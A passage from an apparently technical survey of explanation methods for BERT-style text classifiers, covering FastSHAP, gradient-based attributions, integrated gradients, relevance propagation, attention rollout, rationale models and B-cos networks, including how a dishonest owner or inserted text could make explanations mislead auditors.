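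ExpNet's training labels record what people consider a good reason, so a classifier that manipulates LIME's explanations can't corrupt them. But the labels contain no information about what the classifier actually used. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, ExpNet learns to be plausible rather than faithful. Human annotators would probably mark "experience" and "qualifications" as good reasons for the screening model's decisions, and its owner would not need to falsify anything. Mihaila argues that agreement with people is the more principled standard because deletion tests have weaknesses. Those weaknesses are real, but agreement with people is still not evidence about the model.

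The most promising answer to the problem of false labels comes from an older method. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained an explainer to produce Shapley values without computing any in advance. KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for each input. FastSHAP uses the same regression to train a single network with weights $\theta$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

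where $\phi_i(x;\theta)$ is the network's score for feature $i$ of input $x$, $v_x(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the average runs over many inputs and many subsets. An added correction makes the scores sum to the right total. Jethani and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible network with enough data would reach the exact Shapley values. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model per input to match its accuracy.

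By default, FastSHAP obtains $v_x(S)$ from a stand-in for the original model. Jethani and colleagues first train this second model to predict, from inputs with some features hidden, what the original model outputs for the complete input. The explainer then learns from the stand-in, so the original model only ever receives real inputs. An owner who had prepared false answers for altered inputs would have no opportunity to use them. In the screening example, the stand-in would learn that applications mentioning parental leave tend to fail, because the original model treats real applications that way.

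One drawback is that the explanations can be less faithful to the model, because the stand-in learns what each feature reveals about the output, which is not always what the model uses. If applicants who mention parental leave also tend to mention a nursery, the explanation will attribute part of the output to "nursery" even if the model ignores that word. The method is also unproven on text, since Jethani and colleagues tested it on tables and images. When Yang and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to their classifiers, its scores correlated with the reference labels at only 0.18 on the reviews and 0.23 on the sentence pairs. They attribute this to limited memory, which allowed them just 32 masked copies of each text during training, so an attempt with more memory might do considerably better.

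## Explanations read from gradients, relevance and attention

A trained explainer can be wrong about the classifier, and many researchers prefer to do without one. A neural classifier computes its prediction through a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, and anyone with access to the model can record every intermediate result. These researchers see the explanation as already contained in this computation, so they try to trace the prediction back to the words. Some methods do this with gradients, and others pass shares of the output back through the layers. A third group uses the attention weights that transformers such as BERT compute when making a prediction.

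### Gradient times input

In a weighted sum of words, a word's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by its value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network. If BERT's input vector for token $t$ consists of the numbers $x_{t,1}$ to $x_{t,768}$, and $F$ is the classifier's output for a category, the token's score is

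$$R_t=\sum_{k}x_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,k}} .$$

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered text and keep the intermediate results (a forward pass).
2. Work back from $F$ to the word vectors with the chain rule, using the same procedure that adjusts the weights in training (a backward pass).
3. Multiply each of the 768 numbers by its gradient and add up the products. If BERT has split a word into several tokens, add up their scores.

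$F$ is usually the logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability in its last step. If $F$ were the probability $p$ instead, every word of a text that the classifier was almost certain about would seem unimportant, because $p$ barely changes with the logit when it is close to 0 or 1. In a classifier with two categories, the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. That factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999.

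Two small functions show what gradient times input gets wrong. The first is $F=x_1x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, which could stand for a phrase that counts only when both of its words are present. The gradient for each input is the other input, so both scores are 1 and add up to 2, although $F$ is only 1. Each score correctly gives the effect of removing one word, since removing either takes $F$ from 1 to 0, but the two scores can't both be shares of the output.

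The second function, which Sundararajan and his co-authors use, is $F=1-\max(0,1-x)$. It rises with $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets a score of 0 even though it is the only input. Suppose $x$ counts the words of strong praise in a review, and one such word is enough to raise the classifier's output to its maximum. In a review with both "excellent" and "superb", each word would then get a score of 0. Researchers call this failure saturation.

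Gradient times input has a further problem in large models. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as highly efficient but noisy, because the gradients of deep networks can change erratically between very similar inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gradient identifies the tokens where a slight change would move the output a lot, which does not explain how the model produced that output. Some researchers use only the size of the gradient, without multiplying by the input. These scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the category.

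### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method compares the text with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any information, and collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the text. If $x'$ is the baseline, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

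In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and his co-authors replace every word vector with zeros.
2. Mark out $m$ evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the text. At the point $k/m$, with a zero baseline, every word vector has $k/m$ of its normal size.
3. Run a forward and a backward pass at each point.
4. Average the gradients, multiply them by $x-x'$, and add up the results for each word.

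For $F=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the line from zero runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where both gradients equal $\alpha$. Each gradient averages 1/2 over the line, so each input gets a score of 1/2, and the scores add up to $F$. For $F=1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In the review with "excellent" and "superb", each word would get 1/2.

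The review "not good film" shows the same difference. Let $n$ be 1 if the review contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't, and define $g$ the same way for "good". The formula $F=0.5-0.1n+0.4g-0.6ng$ reproduces all eight probabilities of "positive" that LIME and KernelSHAP used to compute their scores. Differentiating $F$ gives the following scores.

| Word | Gradient times input | Effect of the word when the others are present | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
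|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| good | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In this example, gradient times input matches the deletion test exactly, while integrated gradients matches the Shapley values without trying any subsets of words. The two gradient methods disagree about the sign of "good" for the same reason that the deletion test and the Shapley value do. Neither match would hold exactly for real classifiers, which work on word vectors and apply many other operations.

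The case for integrated gradients rests mainly on axioms, properties that its authors think any attribution should have. They chose this approach because they saw no way to separate the errors of an attribution method from those of the model or of the test. The deletion test, for instance, relies on off-distribution inputs. Their main axioms are:

- *Sensitivity*: if the text and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradients fail this at $x=2$ in the second function above.
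- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however different they are inside.
- *Completeness*: as in SHAP, the scores must add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

Integrated gradients satisfies all three. By a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, any attribution method that satisfies them, is linear, and gives zero to inputs that have no effect must integrate gradients along some path. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

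This does not prove that integrated gradients is the right method, as Sundararajan and his co-authors acknowledge. Averaging over many paths also satisfies the axioms, and one such average gives the Shapley values. The two methods give different answers for $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and his co-authors call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

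The baseline is a larger source of doubt. If the baseline for $F=x_1x_2$ is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changes along the line. A black picture is a valid image that shows nothing, but Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the zero vector corresponds to no valid text. They defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. Sarpong and Commey list other candidates, including the average input, a random training example and, for a sentence, a paraphrase. Arras and colleagues object that a user who doesn't know the true explanation has no basis for choosing among such settings. The baseline is one more setting that a dishonest owner can choose.

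The original paper also used the method to find faults in a network that classified questions by the type of answer they called for. The method gave high scores to sensible phrases, such as "how many" for questions with numerical answers, but also to "charles", which the network had learned to associate with yes-or-no questions. An engineer could act on that finding even if the exact scores depended on the baseline.

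### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output for the chosen category and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the words. Bach and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2015. In an ordinary layer, neuron $j$ adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, $z_j=\sum_i x_iW_{ij}+b_j$. If $R_j$ is the relevance it has received from above, the usual rule gives input $i$

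$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number with the same sign as $z_j$. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a neuron whose relevance is 2, they get 3 and −1. If they contributed 3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 would turn into about 30 and −29. The $\varepsilon$ in the denominator limits such explosions.

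The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what $\varepsilon$ and the constants absorb, so the word scores add up to the output. This property is called conservation and resembles completeness. However, the constants can absorb considerable relevance. For example, the function $F=1-\max(0,1-x)$ is a small network with one hidden neuron. At $x=2$ that neuron outputs 0, so the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance and $x$ gets none. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding saturation through a baseline, but the rule above has no baseline and fails in the same way as the gradient. Sarpong and Commey note that this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks that have no constants and only simple threshold functions.

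Transformers contain operations that this rule doesn't cover. In an attention layer, each token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, all computed from its current vector. The layer compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j .$$

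Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons $z_{ij}$ into weights. A token can therefore affect the result through its value, which supplies content, or through its key and query, which affect where that content goes. Any propagation rule has to divide the relevance between these two routes.

Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 to treat the attention weights as constants and send all the relevance through the values. You and colleagues, who later tested this variant, call it CP-LRP. It gives no credit for directing attention. If "not" affects a review's classification only by making the model attend less to "good", CP-LRP gives "not" nothing for it. Achtibat and colleagues therefore derived rules for both routes, and their method, AttnLRP, explains a text as follows:

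1. Run the classifier on the text, keep all intermediate results, and set the relevance at the output equal to the logit.
2. Pass relevance back through ordinary layers with the rule above. Pass it unchanged through activation functions, which have one input and one output, and through the normalisation steps that rescale each vector.
3. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, give half the relevance to each.
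4. Pass the weights' half back through the softmax. For the weights $A_j$ that one token gives to the others, with relevance $R_{A_j}$, the comparison $z_j$ receives
$$R_{z_j}=z_j\Bigl(R_{A_j}-A_j\sum_m R_{A_m}\Bigr).$$
5. Divide this relevance equally between the query and the key, and continue down to the word vectors. A token's score is the sum of the relevance in its vector.

The softmax rule comes from approximating the softmax by a straight line at its current inputs. This leaves a constant term, which absorbs some relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because the softmax itself has a constant part. With $N$ tokens and all comparisons at zero, it still gives each token a weight of $1/N$. The same approach would be useless for normalisation because the constant would absorb almost all the relevance, so they linearise that step around zero.

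Arras and colleagues show that all these rules amount to gradient times input with a few changes to the backward pass. For AttnLRP, the software splits a product $x_1x_2$ into halves and treats one half as a constant when it computes gradients. This halves the gradients without changing the output. For $F=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), AttnLRP therefore gives 1/2 and 1/2, while gradient times input gives 1 and 1. If $x_1$ is an attention weight and $x_2$ a value, CP-LRP gives 0 and 1. On BERT, this gradient-based implementation ran nearly twice as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

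### The choice of propagation rule

Equal splitting seems fair for two factors, but with three the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with $F=x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where $F$ is 24. A network that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. A network that multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first computes the same function but gives scores of 12, 6 and 6. The scores for the other two methods follow from their formulas, with a zero baseline for integrated gradients.

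| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that when a method violates this axiom, its scores may carry information about a model's architecture as well as about what the model computes. It lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom and LRP among those that don't. This matters to an auditor because an owner could rearrange a network without changing any prediction and still get a different explanation.

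You and colleagues also measured the effect in two small trained attention networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, while their integrated gradients scores were identical. To make the two orders equivalent, the researchers had to leave out the softmax, which sits between the two multiplications in a normal transformer. The result proves that the rule can fail, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is in BERT. They suggest treating larger blocks of the attention layer as a single operation. This would help in the example above, since AttnLRP's rule for a product of three factors, applied in one step, gives each factor 8.

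They also object to how AttnLRP handles the softmax. It uses a straight-line approximation at the current attention weights, but removing a token can change those weights far more than the approximation predicts. With BERT on film reviews, they found that CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, agreed with the effect of removing single tokens at least as well as AttnLRP, and much better on short texts. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. Achtibat and colleagues had concluded from other tests that AttnLRP was more faithful than CP-LRP, so the choice between the two rules depends partly on which test one accepts.

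Researchers had argued about these rules before. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also used a linear approximation of the softmax, but divided the constant term equally among the inputs, whereas AttnLRP lets that term absorb relevance. Achtibat and colleagues report that most such attempts to enforce strict conservation can make the scores numerically unstable. The question is still open. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a 2026 method, DAVE, that again holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. It also observes that all these rules recursively send a quantity from each neuron back to its inputs, and differ in how they divide it.

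Some relevance may also belong to the positions of words. BERT adds a position vector to each word vector so that it can tell "bad, not good" from "good, not bad". In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that word scores alone violate conservation in such models because they omit the relevance that belongs to positions. Their method, PA-LRP, divides the relevance of each input vector between word and position in proportion to their contributions, and has further rules for models that encode position inside the attention layers. It then adds the two parts into one score per token, but counts only positive contributions. As printed, this last step removes evidence against a category, such as "not" in "not good film".

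Every new architecture has also required new rules and new software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which works on the record of elementary operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients. It runs the model once, attaches extra information to each operation, and passes relevance back through the operations in order. The paper calls this model-agnostic because it does not depend on a particular architecture. LIME is model-agnostic in a stronger sense because, unlike DynamicLRP, it does not need the record of the computation.

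### Attention weights and rollout

Attention weights are easy to use as an attribution because the model already computes them for every token. For a BERT classifier, a common choice is the last layer's weights from the classification token to each word, averaged over the attention heads. This uses only 12 of the 144 sets of weights in standard BERT, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A token's vector in a late layer also contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on "film" may reflect information that came from other words in earlier layers.

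Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, addresses this by multiplying the weights across layers. If $A^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, rollout computes

$$\tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\,\tilde A^{(l-1)},$$

starting from the identity matrix, in which each token draws only on itself. The row for the classification token in the last layer gives the word scores. Common implementations first average each $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix, because transformers also carry each token's vector past the attention step unchanged.

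Suppose a model has two layers and rollout is computed without that averaging. In the second layer, the classification token gives a weight of 0.9 to "film" and 0.1 to "not". In the first, "film" gives 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while "not" attends only to itself. The last layer's weights alone rank "film" as more important, but rollout gives "not" a score of $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times1=0.82$ and "film" a score of $0.9\times0.2=0.18$.

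As You and colleagues point out, rollout still ignores the value vectors, which the attention weights multiply, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after the attention step. A token can receive a weight of 0.9 and contribute almost nothing because its value vector is close to zero. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) examines variants that include more of the model, for instance by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient or by the size of the vector it applies to.

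### Is attention an explanation?

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues objected to using attention as an explanation. Most text models were then recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. In such a network, a word can affect the output through the memory as well as through attention, so the attention weights don't capture all of its influence.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent classifiers. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace could also often swap a text's attention weights for very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. If the model would have reached the same answer while attending to other words, it is hard to claim that the original weights explain that answer.

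Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the substitute weights came from a separate search for each text, not from a trained model, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. They also found that on some of the tasks, a classifier with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned weights. Those tasks could not show whether learned attention explains anything, because the classifier hardly needed it.

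The weak correlations count less against attention than they seem to, because the measures Jain and Wallace compared it with don't necessarily agree with each other. In experiments by You and colleagues, integrated gradients scores had almost no correlation with the effect of removing single words from film reviews, so the same standard would also rule out integrated gradients as an explanation.

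But Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence shows only that attention can be informative under some conditions, not that the weights for a particular text are faithful. Some objections also don't depend on the disputed experiments. Achtibat and colleagues note that attention is not specific to a category, so the same weights would have to explain both why a review is 80% negative and why it is 20% positive. Since the weights are never negative, they also can't show that "not" and "good" pull in opposite directions. According to You and colleagues, some transformers perform surprisingly well when researchers replace their learned attention with fixed patterns that ignore the text. Much of the processing must therefore happen elsewhere in the model.

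The evidence supports using attention weights as clues rather than as final importance scores. AT2 does this by learning how much to rely on each attention head.

### Which methods leave the input unaltered

Integrated gradients is not strictly perturbation-free. It deletes no words, but it runs the model on scaled-down copies of all the word vectors, which no text would produce. SmoothGrad, another common method, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients to reduce their erratic variation. Arras and colleagues describe both methods as averaging gradients over perturbed samples. The remaining methods use only the unaltered text.

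| Method | Passes for one text | Altered inputs | Access needed | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | None | Gradients | Saturation and noisy scores |
| SmoothGrad | 1 forward and 1 backward per noisy copy | Word vectors with noise | Gradients, and a way to submit word vectors | Results depend on the amount and type of noise |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and as many backward | Word vectors between the baseline and the text | Gradients, and a way to submit word vectors | Choice of baseline |
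| CP-LRP and AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | None | Control over the backward pass | Choice of propagation rule |
| Attention weights, rollout | 1 forward | None | Attention weights | Ignores values and feed-forward layers; same scores for every category |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients needed 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a pass through the model, to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000. In the example $F=x_1x_2$, their formula gives a sum of 1.05 with 20 steps and 1.003 with 300. The method therefore takes much less computation than LIME with 5,000 copies, but not less than KernelSHAP with 200. Its advantages over KernelSHAP, for similar computation, are that it always gives the same scores for the same baseline and number of steps, and that the user can check from the sum whether there were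 enough steps.

An auditor's choice of method would depend on their access to the model. An interface that accepts only text and returns gradients would allow gradient times input but not integrated gradients, which also requires the auditor to submit word vectors. AttnLRP requires changing how the model computes gradients, so the owner would have to permit this or hand over the weights.

An explanation can depend on how the model treats unnatural inputs even when the input is left unaltered. The gradient at a word's vector describes what would happen if the vector moved slightly, but the moved vector usually belongs to no word. Ordinary training rewards the right outputs for real texts and controls the gradients around them only indirectly. Gradient times input therefore still depends on behaviour that users never see. Relevance propagation and attention weights depend more directly on numbers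 that the model computed for the text, but they also depend on how its builder arranged the computation, which a dishonest owner controls along with the gradients.

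## Classifiers that supply their own explanation

Gradients, relevance and attention weights explain classifiers trained only to be accurate. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the usual distinction: people can understand an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, without further processing, but need a secondary method to explain a deep network. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, suggest that these secondary methods often fail because ordinary training does not make a network explainable.

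For text, most researchers taking this approach have kept the neural network and changed it to produce an explanation along with its decision. As *UNIREX* (2021) points out, a classifier redesigned in this way may make more mistakes, whereas an explanation method added after training, like those covered so far, cannot affect the classifier's accuracy.

### Rationale models

A rationale model splits the classifier into a selector, which reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and a predictor, which decides from those words alone. The selected words are called the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in 2016, and Chen, He and colleagues describe it in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) as follows:

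1. The selector $R$ reads the text $x$ and gives each word a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop). The resulting list is the mask, $m=R(x)$.
2. The model blanks out every word with a 0, which leaves $m\odot x$.
3. The predictor $C$ computes the category from what remains, $\hat y=C(m\odot x)$.

The two parts learn together from texts with correct labels, so nobody has to mark the important words by hand. Left to itself, the selector could simply keep everything. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), Zhang, Kong and colleagues give the loss for Lei's model, which prevents this with a penalty:

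$$-\log p(y\mid m\odot x)+\lambda\left|\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{L}-S\right| .$$

Here $\lVert m\rVert$ is the number of words kept, $L$ is the length of the text, and $S$ is the share of words the researchers want the model to keep. Both studies used a set of beer reviews that average 143 tokens each. Human annotators marked about 18% of the tokens as relevant, so a rationale of similar size has about 26 tokens.

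The predictor receives only the words in the rationale, so if "film" is not among them, no deletion test is needed to show that the predictor did not use it. This holds only if the predictor receives the words themselves. The vectors that the selector computes for each word contain information from the rest of the text, so passing them to the predictor would also pass on information about unselected words. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving the selector and the predictor separate copies of BERT.

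Rationale models also avoid the problem of off-distribution text in one respect. LIME gives fragments to a classifier that normally processes whole texts, whereas a rationale model's predictor is trained and used on fragments. An owner therefore can't add special behaviour for fragments without also changing the model's real decisions.

However, this explanation is coarser than an attribution. It only includes or excludes each word, so a rationale of "not good" doesn't show that the two words affect the prediction in opposite directions. The predictor is also still a neural network, and nothing explains how it maps 26 tokens to a category.

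Chen and colleagues compared two rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA, with an ordinary BERT classifier that reads the full text. VIB samples its masks at random during training and, once trained, keeps the highest-scoring words or sentences. SPECTRA computes its mask by solving an optimisation problem with a limit on how much text it may keep. The first number in each cell is accuracy on the original texts, and the second is accuracy after they inserted a distracting sentence. For SQuAD, the numbers are F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer.

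| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Judging answers to questions (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

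On the original texts, the rationale models lost no points on beer reviews, about 5 on hotel reviews, and 3 to 7 on FEVER and MultiRC. On SQuAD, VIB lost 10 points and SPECTRA almost 22. When VIB also learned from the evidence sentences marked in the training data, it recovered most of its loss on FEVER and SQuAD, scoring 90.2 and 86.5, and more than half of its loss on MultiRC.

### What the selection can hide

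The selector reads the whole text, and the words it chooses as the rationale don't show why it chose them. Wang and colleagues object that both parts of the model are neural networks, so the selection is as opaque as the decision it is supposed to explain.

The selection can even encode the answer. Suppose the selector works out the category from the whole review, then keeps only a comma if the review is negative and only a full stop if it is positive. The predictor learns that commas mean "negative" and is right as often as the selector. The loss above measures only whether the prediction is correct and how many words the selector kept, so it cannot distinguish this model from one that selects "not good". Choosing one word out of twenty can convey up to $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits, and a code for two categories needs only one bit.

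Misleading explanations can arise without anyone intending them. Zhang and colleagues describe a known failure called degeneration, which starts when a poorly trained selector picks more or less meaningless tokens and the predictor overfits to them. Further training then does little to improve the selector, and the model keeps selecting those tokens. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making the selector and predictor share an encoder, or by training them at different speeds. A selector may also learn to pick words that merely tend to occur with the right answer, such as comments on a beer's taste when the task is to judge its appearance.

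In the screening example, a selector could pass only the word "qualifications" to the predictor when an application mentions "parental leave", and only "experience" when it doesn't. The predictor would then reject the applications that mention parental leave without receiving those words. Sufficiency, which measures how well the top words alone reproduce the prediction, would be perfect because the predictor receives nothing else. But an auditor who can run the predictor separately could find that it rejects any application reduced to "qualifications", and the firm would struggle to give an innocent reason for that.

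### Rationale models and inserted text

A selector that ignores irrelevant text should protect the predictor from it. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence at the beginning or end of each text without changing the correct answer. Random words and arbitrary sentences from Wikipedia lowered all the models' scores by only 1 or 2 points. The table shows the results for sentences the researchers wrote to resemble the task's material.

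Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust, because they lost less accuracy than the full-text classifier on four of the five tasks. Their scores after the insertion are less favourable. On SQuAD, both rationale models lost fewer points but still scored below the full-text classifier, because they had started much lower. On MultiRC, all three models ended within a point of each other. The clear gains are on beer reviews, where both rationale models finished almost 30 points ahead, and on FEVER, but only for VIB.

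On hotel reviews, SPECTRA's score fell to 51.3%, close to the 50% achieved by always guessing the more common category. The inserted sentences used words that matter in reviews of a hotel's cleanliness. When the sentence described the writer's car as "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". The selectors had apparently learned to pick certain words regardless of what they described.

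On the hotel reviews, VIB's accuracy fell by almost 35 points, but agreement between the words it selected and those human annotators had marked barely changed, from 23.5 to 22.6. Comparing the explanations with human ones would therefore not have revealed the problem. Training on human rationales didn't help. On MultiRC, it more than doubled agreement with human annotators on the original texts, but the model then selected the inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. Training the selector to ignore random Wikipedia sentences worked better. On FEVER, the share of texts for which VIB selected the right evidence and left out the inserted sentence rose from about 32% to 65%.

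Zhang and colleagues studied input-side manipulation, where the prediction has to stay the same. They tested five rationale models on five datasets, with full access to the models, and found all of them vulnerable. For SPECTRA on the beer reviews, the effect depended on the kind of edit. In the main test, accuracy hardly moved, from 91.67% to 91.13%, but agreement with human rationales fell from 38.56 to 26.94, and the model selected about half of the inserted words for its rationale. When they repeated the test with distracting sentences like those of Chen and colleagues, accuracy fell from 91.07% to 76.92%, but agreement fell only from 38.30 to 37.04, and the model selected about 15% of the inserted words.

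The inserted words made some models more likely to select punctuation and other meaningless tokens. In one model's results on the beer reviews, this happened in 57% of the affected texts. Using a stronger encoder or training on human rationales did not prevent such changes, and training that made predictions more robust did little to make the explanations more robust. The same insertions worked somewhat less well on models that the researchers had not used to find them. Many of the insertions were strings of unrelated words that a human reader would notice at once, so the results are stronger evidence that the models are vulnerable than that an editor could exploit them unnoticed.

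### Outputs that split into word contributions

Wang and colleagues take a different approach, in which the classifier still reads every word but its output is a sum of word contributions. Their starting point is that many networks behave like a linear function whose coefficients depend on the input,

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x+b(x).$$

For any given text, $W(x)x$ divides into one contribution per word. In an ordinary network this division is incomplete, because the constants $b(x)$ belong to no word, and it is often noisy. A B-cos network removes all the constants and replaces each linear step with

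$$\hat w^{T}x\;\lvert\cos(x,\hat w)\rvert^{\,B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is a weight vector of length 1. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear step. A larger $B$ shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. At the value that Wang and colleagues chose, $B=1.5$, an input with a cosine of 0.9 keeps 95% of its output and one with a cosine of 0.1 keeps 32%. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task, and irrelevant words get smaller contributions.

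Wang and colleagues build such a classifier by making these changes to a pre-trained BERT and then training it on the task. Explaining a text requires no altered copies of it, and on the same model this took less than a hundredth of the time LIME needed with 3,000 copies.

The contributions add up exactly to the classifier's output for the category, but an exact sum does not show that this is the only correct way to divide the output. Like CP-LRP, the method treats attention weights as fixed coefficients, so it gives a word no credit for influencing those weights, yet the sum is still exact.

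The redesign lowered accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 94.06% to 89.85%, an increase of about 70% in errors. Extra pre-training then raised accuracy to 91.75%. Wang and colleagues report a loss of about 1% on both news topics (AG News) and hate speech (HateXplain), but in their detailed results, HateXplain accuracy fell by about 2 points, from 80.77% to 78.64%.

In deletion tests, B-cos explanations beat every other method tried. Their comprehensiveness was on average 14.63 points higher than that of the best method on ordinary BERT. But this figure compares explanations of two different classifiers, and the B-cos classifier's output often changes more when words are deleted. Switching to the B-cos classifier was enough to raise LIME's score on IMDB from 51.45 to 70.05. A fairer comparison uses the same classifier for all methods.

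| Dataset | Best other method on ordinary BERT | Best other method on B-cos BERT | B-cos explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.16 | 57.99 | 64.22 |
| IMDB | 58.29 | 70.05 | 75.33 |
| HateXplain | 44.86 | 44.93 | 59.66 |

On the same classifier, the average gain is about 8.7 points, which is still substantial, particularly for a method that needs no altered copies of the input to produce its scores.

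Wang and colleagues also ran a test without deletion. They joined texts from different categories and measured how much of the positive credit for each category went to the text from that category. B-cos explanations scored highest on AG News and HateXplain, but on IMDB they scored 70.27, slightly below the 71.29 of sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT.

The redesign can make a classifier worse in ways that accuracy does not show. In the hate-speech data, annotators had labelled 49% of the test texts containing the word "black" as toxic. Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53% of these texts, the B-cos version with $B=1.5$ for 57%, and a version with $B=2.5$ for 74%. Wang and colleagues argue that clearer explanations make such biases easier to find. This is plausible, but they left testing it to future work.

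### Asking a language model for its reasons

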